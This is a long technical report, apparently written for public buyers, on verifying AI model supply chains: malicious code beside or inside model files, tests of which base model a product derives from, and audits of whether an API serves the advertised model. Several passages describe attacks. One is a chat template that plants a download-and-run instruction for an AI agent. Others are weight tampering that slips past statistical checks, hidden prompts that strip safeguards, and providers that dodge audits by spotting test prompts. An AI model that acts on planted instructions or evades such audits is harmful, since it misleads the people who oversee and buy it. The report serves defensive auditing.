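Because scanners miss things, staff should first load the model on a machine with no government data, passwords or internet access. They can then watch for attempts to open connections or read files that the model doesn't need. ModelShield's 37 misses show the limits of this approach. In 23 cases the hidden code only did something harmless, such as printing a message, so these misses matter less. Another four files targeted Windows, while the test machines ran Linux, and five needed software that wasn't installed. The isolated machine should therefore have the same operating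 system and software as the one that will run the model.

### The software around the weights

Attackers often put the malicious code beside the weights instead of inside them. The fake Privacy Filter came with a script that users had to run to start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and that command downloaded a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News notes that the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository. Such a change would not have altered the hash of any file in the repository.

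Loading a model can run malicious code even without a separate start script. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security firm JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026. The configuration file of a fake Llama model pointed to the attacker's Python files. Loading the model with the "trust_remote_code" option on would have run those files before reading any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims, but the site had shown no warning for one of the models. Staff should leave this option off unless someone has reviewed the code.

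Attackers can also hide an attack in the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The template comes with the model whether or not the weights are in safetensors. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for attacks on GGUF files, a format popular for running models on local machines. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two, the attacker had appended a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The attacker later changed the templates so that the model would tell users to run a command that extracted and started the program. In another attack, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction for an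 AI agent to download and run a script.

Pinning would have kept out the altered templates, but not the hidden program, which was already in the files. The agency should also check the verification tool itself. NVIDIA advises users to verify the tool's hash when they install it, in case they have downloaded a lookalike.

### Quantized copies

Many people run a GGUF copy of a model that someone other than the developer has quantized, and the developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. The person who quantized it can sign the new file, but that only identifies who made it. To show that the file is a faithful copy, someone has to repeat the quantization from the original weights and get an identical file.

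*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its files. The full-precision weights and other source data were available for up to 148 of them, but no publisher had fully recorded the software environment. Compiler settings affect how numbers are rounded, so two honest attempts to reproduce a file can give different results.

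Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and reproduced only one from the information on the model cards. When they also used a compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. These missing details are easy to record. The compiler setting that made results agree across different processors had a negligible effect on quality in their test.

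A near match with the developer's release isn't enough to verify a model file. In one test, Liu and Tsai changed the weights for a single token so that a model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was small enough to pass for a rounding difference, and none of their three statistical checks detected the tampering. An exact rebuild would have exposed it, but wouldn't reveal a fault already in the original weights.

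### What the benefits agency learns

The agency downloads the March release named in the AI-BOM, and the file's hash and signature match the developer's. The agency now has a genuine copy of the base model for later tests. It also knows that the release exists as described, which rules out a simple error in the integrator's record.

When an integrator fine-tunes a model, the new weights don't match the developer's hash, and the developer's signature doesn't cover them. The integrator can sign the new files and include the base model's hash in its signed statement. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face even named a base model, though some of the others were originals. If the integrator hands over its weights, the agency can check them against the integrator's signature. If a reseller has quantized the weights, an inspector with both files and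 the recorded settings could repeat the quantization and compare the results.

The integrator could still have downloaded and verified the March release and then fine-tuned a different model. The agency has to compare the integrator's model directly with the March release to check for this.

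## Testing which earlier model a product was built on

Suppliers sometimes leave the base model out of their product descriptions. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The company didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a user worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. The model name in one request included "kimi-k2p5".

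Anysphere confirmed the connection, and one of its founders said the company should have disclosed the base model at launch. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership. So Anysphere had permission, but a customer with a rule against Chinese models could have broken that rule without knowing.

The user was lucky that the interception worked, because the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception and Anysphere soon blocked it again. An agency should still look for model names in its own traffic and logs, because this takes almost no effort, but a supplier can easily rename a model. A lineage test compares the outputs or weights of the product with those of the models it might derive from, so it doesn't rely on names.

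### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only black-box access. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the new model keeps much of the original model's behavior.

The tester prepares a few thousand unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Sentences with an obvious next word are no use, because almost any model would complete them the same way. The tester sends each sentence to the product and to the suspected parent model, and records the first token each produces. The similarity score is the share of sentences for which the two tokens match.

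Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the score means little without a baseline. The large and medium versions of GPT-2, which count as separate pre-trained models in the study, matched on 64% of prompts. The tester therefore also compares the product with control models, which do similar work to the suspected parent but aren't ancestors of the product. The product has to resemble the suspected parent more than it resembles any control.

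A statistical test then checks whether each of these differences is too large to be due to chance. Suppose the product matches the suspected parent on 36% of prompts and the closest control on 33%. With 3,000 prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally similar to the product. With 1,000 prompts, it would arise about 8% of the time, too often for the gap to count as evidence.

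Each extra control is another chance of a fluke, so the test uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to keep the overall risk at 5%. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The test flags the product only if all ten probabilities are below their limits.

An auditor with no particular suspect can test many possible parents together. The auditor first finds which of the candidates and controls is most similar to the product. If that model is a control, the test ends without a flag. Otherwise, the auditor checks whether that model is significantly more similar to the product than every other model is.

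### How well it works

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Benchmark A contained 100 fine-tuned versions of ten well-known models. Benchmark B was more varied, with 531 smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's flags were correct (precision), and the test traced 80–90% of derived models to the right parent (recall).

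| Prompts | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. The test picks up weaker similarities as prompts are added, and some of these have causes other than one model being built on the other, such as similar training data. An agency therefore can't make a doubtful flag reliable just by sending more prompts.

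The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on benchmark A and below 10% on B. Two medical models developed independently may give similar answers because they share a specialism, and with only general-purpose controls, one would look as if it were built on the other. For the benefits agency's assistant, the controls should include other models that handle official letters well.

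*Who Built This Model?* (2026) criticises black-box methods in general as sensitive to prompt design. The criticism is fair for hand-picked questions, but when Nikolić and colleagues repeated their test with five random sets of 1,000 prompts, the results varied by only 1–4%.

Two other limits are more serious for a public buyer. The test assumes that the supplier isn't trying to evade it, but a supplier who conceals a base model may well try. It also assumes that the tester can send any text and see the model's direct continuation. The benefits agency's assistant instead wraps each letter in the integrator's own instructions and returns a summary, so the agency would need the integrator to provide direct access to the fine-tuned model for the test.

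Shortcuts can mislead. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, and two services that always report the same number probably split text in the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that comparing these counts isn't a reliable test of whether two models belong to the same family. It recommends fixing the threshold for a match in advance and trying it on models that weren't used to choose it, which is good advice for any lineage test.

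### A list of possible ancestors

A product can have several ancestors, for example if someone fine-tuned a model that was already a fine-tuned version of another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that lists likely ancestors instead of naming just one.

The method starts with a pool of candidates and measures how far each one's answers are from the product's. It then tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain. To estimate the effect of chance, it repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt and checks how often the shuffled pool produces an equally extreme result. If the closest candidate stands out, the method moves it to the list and repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out.

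The user chooses an error rate, say 5%, and the method guarantees that the list contains every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unrelated models also end up on the list, and listing an unrelated model is the error that would harm an honest supplier.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. It holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity; Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 by default. It doesn't cover ancestors missing from the candidate pool. The proof also assumes that the true ancestors are all equally close to the product, and closer than any other candidate. But Qiu and colleagues found that similarity falls with each generation, so a grandparent is usually further away than a parent. For chains of fine-tuning, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

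The benchmark contained 455 models with roughly 135 million to 3 billion weights. When two of the 50 candidates were ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases, and its lists averaged 2.1 names. The wrong names it adds are often models from the same family as the true parent. A buyer who only wants to know which company made the base model may be able to tolerate these errors.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a supplier could use the test's p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value as evidence that its model isn't derived from any candidate. In their data, the average score was above 0.85 for unrelated models and close to zero for derived ones. But a high p-value only means the test found no sign of derivation, which can also happen when heavy retraining has hidden the link, so a public body shouldn't accept it as proof of independent development.

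### How often a flag is right

Precision depends on the share of tested models that are really derived, and that share is probably much lower in a market than in a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark had 100 derived models and 100 independent ones, and the test had 85% recall and 92% precision. The test would flag 85 of the derived models. If those were 92% of all its flags, it would also have flagged about seven independent models, a false-positive rate of about 7%.

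The real share of derived models was higher in benchmark B, at 383 of 531, or 72%. That left only 148 independent models that the test could wrongly flag as derived. With 2,000 prompts, the test made about 295 correct flags and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 were independent models, the false-positive rate would be 17%. This is an upper limit because some of the 26 were derived models that the test matched to the wrong parent. Benchmark A can't be used to measure the false-positive rate because all its tested models were derived.

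The table applies these rates to 2,000 products, assuming for the example that 100 of them (5%) have a hidden base model.

| Test | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, if half the benchmark were derived | 85 | 140 | 38% |
| Nikolić and colleagues, with the real share (worst case) | 77 | 329 | 19% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 97 | 57 | 63% |
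| Nikolić and colleagues, with one named parent | 77 | 2 | 97% |

The third row uses a trial by Qiu and colleagues. Half the cases in that trial had a true parent, and precision and recall were both above 97%. Even with a test that good, more than a third of the flags could be wrong.

The last row covers a narrower question, whether the product derives from one particular model, and 5% of the products do. A wrong match counts as a false positive only if the test names that model rather than any other, so Nikolić and colleagues estimate precision at 97%. That is probably too optimistic, because they drew the wrong parents at random, while auditors usually suspect a model that resembles the product, where mistakes are more likely. Still, an agency will learn more by testing a specific suspicion than by screening every product against every known model.

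The benefits agency wants to confirm the integrator's declaration that its model comes from the March release. The more important error here is a missed match. With recall between 77% and 89%, the test would fail to confirm 11% to 23% of truthful declarations, so a failed match would justify only a request for the training logs.

Newer studies have begun to report results more usefully. *SetPrint* (2026) compares black-box tests by the share of derived models they catch at a 1% false-positive rate. In the market above, a positive result from a test that caught 80% at that rate would be right about four times out of five.

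### Comparing weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of computing units, whose order is arbitrary because they are interchangeable before training begins. Fine-tuning doesn't change this order, so the 17th unit in a layer of a fine-tuned model still resembles the 17th unit in the same layer of its parent. If the two models started separately, the best match for that unit could be anywhere in the layer.

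The test pairs the most similar units in the two models and calculates how likely such an orderly match would be if the models had been trained independently. Under fairly mild assumptions about training, this probability is exact, whatever data either developer used. The auditor needs no control models and doesn't have to rely on the supplier's account of its training.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained further on an amount of data equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training data.

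A supplier could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first realigns the units. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it separated related from unrelated models in all their trials, even when they retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on parts of models, and identified which of Llama 3.1-8B's layers Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

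Some weight-based tests are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning lowered the scores of two older measures, and that one of them showed almost no link to the parent after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. *SELF* (2025) detected fine-tuned and pruned relatives of Llama-2-7B and linked a merged model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to its parent models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests designed for text models performed poorly on models that also handle other input, such as images. This could affect the benefits agency if its assistant reads scanned letters directly.

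### Larger models

Both output tests have been evaluated only on models with up to about 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. The tests would work the same way on a larger model, but their error rates could differ.

Zhu and colleagues used a weight-based test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) concludes that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE appears to derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. It bases this on a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in part of the two models' weights, far above the usual level for unrelated models.

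A dispute in South Korea shows why that comparison with unrelated models is essential. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage was competing in a government programme for models developed independently in Korea. The claim was based on a 96.8% similarity in certain sections of the weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage opened its full training records at a public session the next day.

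The accuser's company later withdrew its technical conclusion. The weights it had compared are scaling factors, which are nearly all positive in any model, so they look alike whoever trained them. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports that an unrelated Microsoft model had a similarity of 0.99 to both Solar and GLM. After subtracting the average from each set of weights, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to 0.01, while a model known to be fine-tuned from GLM still scored 1.0.

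### What should count as derived

Another company, Naver Cloud, lost its place in the same Korean programme because of how the government defined an independent model. Its model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can use, from Alibaba's Qwen family. In *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, Lee reports a 99.51% match between Naver's encoder and Qwen's, which Naver didn't dispute.

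Naver had the right to use the encoder, and SemiAnalysis defends the company by noting that encoders are separate networks. But the science ministry required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights, and it disqualified Naver in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). An official told The Asia Business Daily that, as far as he knew, Naver hadn't asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders. Under a definition that covered only the language model, the same match might have had no consequences.

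Composer 2 plainly began as Kimi, but it arguably falls outside two definitions of derivation. Nikolić and colleagues define derivation as customisation that takes far less computing than training from scratch, and Qiu and colleagues similarly refer to "lighter customizations". Anysphere said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights, and handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Anysphere's share of the computing at 85%. A rule based on shares of computing would also depend on figures that only the supplier has.

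Definitions also differ on distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. *Stemma* (2026), a black-box method, includes distillation among the changes that can link a model to its source. The two approaches could therefore produce opposite results for the same product, each correct under its own definition.

Some models draw on the work of two developers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and was trained further on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. A test that compares weights would link it to Alibaba. If an order bars models "derived from" DeepSeek's without defining the phrase, no test can settle whether this one is covered.

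| How the supplier made the product | Contains the earlier model's weights? | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, altered | Weight tests give strong evidence; output tests weaken as training increases |
| Merging several models | Yes, from each of them | Some weight tests detect it; Qiu and colleagues allow for several ancestors but tried only chains of fine-tuning |
| Borrowing a component, such as an encoder | Yes, in that component | A weight test of the component can detect it; a test of text outputs may miss it |
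| Distillation into a new model | No | Weight tests find no link; similar outputs may have other causes |

For most public contracts, it seems best to call a product derived if any part of it began from another model's trained weights, however much training followed. This definition covers Composer 2 and Naver's encoder, and an auditor with the weights can test for this kind of derivation. It also helps with security, since a flaw in the original weights may survive later training. Suppliers should have to declare distillation separately, because the evidence for it will mostly be training records.

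The definition also determines what an agency can do with a test result. If the contract prohibits undeclared weights from another model, a strong match in a weight test is direct evidence of a breach once the auditor has ruled out the kind of false match that misled Sionic AI. A match between outputs is weaker evidence, because shared training data or distillation could also explain it. It would justify asking the integrator for its starting weights and training logs, as Upstage's critics in effect did, but not ending the contract.

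## Testing which model an API is serving

The integrator's training logs can show how it made its fine-tuned model, but not which model the reseller runs when a caseworker submits a letter. A buyer can look for substitution by sending requests to the API and comparing the answers with those of a reference, a copy of the right model that the buyer trusts.

### What the tests compare

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Cai and colleagues therefore state the problem in terms of probabilities. For a prompt x, P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the model specified in the contract gives the answer y, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the live service gives it. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal for every prompt the buyer might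 send. The auditor rejects it only if the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Auditors normally fix the false-positive rate in advance, often at 5%, and then compare tests by their power, which is the share of substitutions a test catches (100% minus the false-negative rate).

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the outputs differ, but not why. Most kinds of difference have both an honest and a dishonest explanation.

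| Difference | Honest explanation | Dishonest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | The host considers the loss of quality negligible, or has disclosed it | The host charges for full precision |
| Another model | The host diverts requests to another version when servers are busy | The host runs a cheaper model to increase its margin |
| Added system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The product needs a role, a format or safety rules | The instructions hide the model's identity or weaken its safeguards |

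Different chips and software also round numbers differently, and this alone can change an answer. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with random sampling turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. An auditor therefore can't just compare answers word for word.

### Why asking the model doesn't work

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions 500 times each. The models usually named their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with a system prompt. When the researchers told three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, they identified themselves correctly much less often. A correct name is therefore very weak evidence that the API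 is serving the advertised model, though a wrong name is a good reason to question the supplier.

Software that recognises a model's writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. But Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a common test of general knowledge, and a quantized copy scored 77.8%.

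### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a standard problem in statistics. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and the API, collects a sample of answers from each, and tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar the answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two:

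MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two API answers to it, and E means the average. k counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two API answers also agree at 20, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 14. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the API ran the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

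To test whether a value such as 12 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues collected about ten answers to each of 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, or 250 in all. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some members of the Llama family.

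The first large survey of real services, in summer 2024, covered 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one Llama model. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for example, differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The survey is too old to show how these companies behave now, but it showed that well-known hosts can serve altered models without telling customers.

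### One request per prompt

An API provider can easily spot an audit that sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and runs each one 100 times on a local reference model.

The test scores every answer by how high each of its tokens appears in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. The auditor then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 API answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If the ranks cluster more than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that the models are the same.

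Zhu, Ye and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged the statistical power over that range. A test that could detect nothing would score about 0.05 in the table.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
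| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests are good at detecting hidden prompts and fairly good at detecting heavy quantization, but they almost always miss 8-bit copies. A buyer may not mind an 8-bit copy if it works well enough, but can't rely on these tests to enforce a contract that requires full precision.

The researchers also checked four live endpoints and found significant differences at two of them. At a third, which Hugging Face ran, the MMD test flagged the service every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time. An auditor should look for trivial causes like this before accusing a provider.

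### Checking token probabilities

When an API returns token probabilities, they carry far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" and asked for one token. They did this ten times for each of two services, averaged the logarithm of each token's probability, and tested whether the averages differed. On models with up to 8 billion weights, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

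Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned these probabilities. Their test also detects changes in chips and software, which they deliberately count as changes to the service. It therefore works best for comparing a service with its own earlier behaviour, as a buyer would during a contract. If an agency instead compares the service with a copy of the model on its own machines, the equipment could explain a small difference.

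### Closed models

A buyer can't run a closed model's weights, so the developer's official API has to be the reference. Testing against it can show whether a reseller's service behaves like the official one, but not whether the developer itself serves the model it advertises. The reference can also change whenever the developer updates the service.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is serving the official model, using questions at the edge of that model's knowledge. The model keeps giving the same answer to these questions, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. Common facts are unsuitable because every good model knows them, and very obscure ones are unsuitable because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The auditor uses the official API to find suitable questions, all with numerical answers, and records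 the answers, then puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches.

The official API doesn't always match its own earlier answers, so the test allows for some mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a mismatch rate of 1.3% on 224 questions. Because that figure is uncertain, the test adds a margin and flags a reseller only if its mismatch rate reaches roughly 7%.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 models, using 105 to 681 questions for each. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials, or in 28 later ones that included newer models, but 44 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tested, cost about $0.67 once the questions had been prepared.

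They also changed the system prompt, the randomness of the answers and the use of retrieved documents, as an honest reseller might. Their own test flagged none of the 30 honest services, while the MMD test flagged 29. The MMD test correctly detected that the outputs had changed, but most buyers want to know whether the model has changed. An auditor who uses the MMD test has to give the reference model the same instructions and settings as the live service.

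### What surveys of resellers found

| Survey | Sellers | Endpoints | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Nine hosts of Llama models | 31 | 11 |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | 11 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Six anonymised resellers | 28 | 7 |

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models without documenting where they get it. The study found 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. At two of the three, the supposed GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

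The share of failures in this survey is uncertain because estimates of LLMmap's false-positive rate differ. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a rate of 3%, but in Fang and colleagues' trials LLMmap flagged five of 16 services that were serving the model they advertised. At that higher rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 endpoints even if all of them served the advertised model.

Their results also show that a service can pass an identity test and still perform much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. A public body should therefore also test how well the service does the body's own work.

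Fang and colleagues' survey suggests that a low price is a useful warning sign. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one API. It found substituted models, bills that didn't match the published prices, and poor retention of earlier parts of a conversation. A gateway can cause the last problem by silently dropping text to save money. A benefits agency using such a gateway could get a summary that leaves out the start of a long case file.

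A government wouldn't normally use most of the sellers in the 2026 surveys. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues excluded official cloud channels such as Microsoft's Azure, and found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs. The surveys show that substitution probably happens, but an agency can't use them to estimate how common it is among authorised resellers.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

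A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to another model. If the share is ε, the live service's answers follow a mixture of two distributions:

P_actual = (1 − ε) × P_spec + ε × P_alt

where P_alt belongs to the substitute. Suppose an auditor compares the average score of the API's answers with the reference average. If the provider substitutes one request in ten, the average moves only a tenth as far as it would under full substitution. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many answers. In general, the sample grows by a factor of 1/ε². If 250 answers are enough to detect full substitution, the auditor needs about 25,000 to detect substitution of one request in ten.

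The MMD test also loses power when only some of the answers come from a substitute model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

Partial substitution is easier to detect if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the genuine model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a test called IRIS that looks for such telltale answers by asking for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. If a share q of the substitute's answers are telltale, the number of requests needed to see at least one is

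n = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With δ at 5%, ε at 10% and q at 50%, n is 60. Halving ε doubles the number of requests instead of quadrupling it.

| Share of requests substituted | Growth in sample when comparing averages | Requests IRIS needed in trials |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 times | 8 |
| 20% | 25 times | 16 |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 |
| 5% | 400 times | 64 |

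The figures in the last column are optimistic because they are medians for pairs of clearly different models, and they measure how well the test ranks services, not how well it performs at a fixed false-positive rate. The auditor also needs good evidence that the genuine model almost never gives the telltale answers. For a 60-request audit with a 5% false-positive rate, the genuine model must give them less than 0.1% of the time, and confirming that would take about 3,600 reference answers.

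The version of IRIS that Zhang, Zhang and Qin recommend for real audits controls false positives and follows the 1/ε² rule. When a service substituted another model on 30% of requests, an 80-request test caught it 85% of the time. The test wrongly flagged 1.7% of services that made no substitutions. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

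Fang and colleagues' test also needs the provider to substitute another model on a fairly large share of requests. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% power only when that share was at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models. It would often miss a provider that substituted another model on one request in ten.

A buyer could afford 25,000 short requests, since Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar for an audit that used 250. But a sample that large would also detect small, legitimate differences in how providers run the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, because the providers used different quantization and software. A difference detected with a very large sample is therefore weak evidence of substitution unless the auditor knows exactly how the host runs the model.

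### Which providers the tests fail against

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like any others. If the provider can recognise a test and send it to the genuine model, a larger sample won't help. The tests are also weak against a provider that substitutes a closely related model or a lightly quantized copy, or that substitutes another model for only a small share of requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the answers that identify a better one.

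Ordinary-looking prompts make a test harder for a provider to recognise. The rank test uses real conversations, and Fang and colleagues can reword their questions in many ways without losing accuracy. But Zhu, Ye and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and Fang and colleagues say theirs offers no guarantee against a provider that recognises the test questions perfectly. A clean result is good evidence against crude, wholesale substitution, but much weaker evidence when the provider is trying to avoid detection.

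### Testing with the provider's help

Auditing can be easier when the provider cooperates. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a hidden mark in that summary. For each model, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. Each model has a different list, so the auditor can later count how many tokens in a summary come from each list and work out which model probably wrote it.

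In trials on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, the test caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the detection rate on maths problems from almost 100% to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the genuine model 63% of the time.

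The proposal assumes that the provider gives the auditor access to each model beforehand, runs the add-on and can't extract the key. It would suit a closed model whose developer trusts an auditor but won't give the weights to customers. But it checks only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. A buyer would also need evidence that the same model wrote both.

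### Hardware attestation and proofs of inference

With hardware attestation, the buyer relies on a signed statement from the chip instead of statistics. The host loads the model and the software that runs it into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the host's staff can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the loaded model and software and signs the result. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value, such as the one in the AI-BOM.

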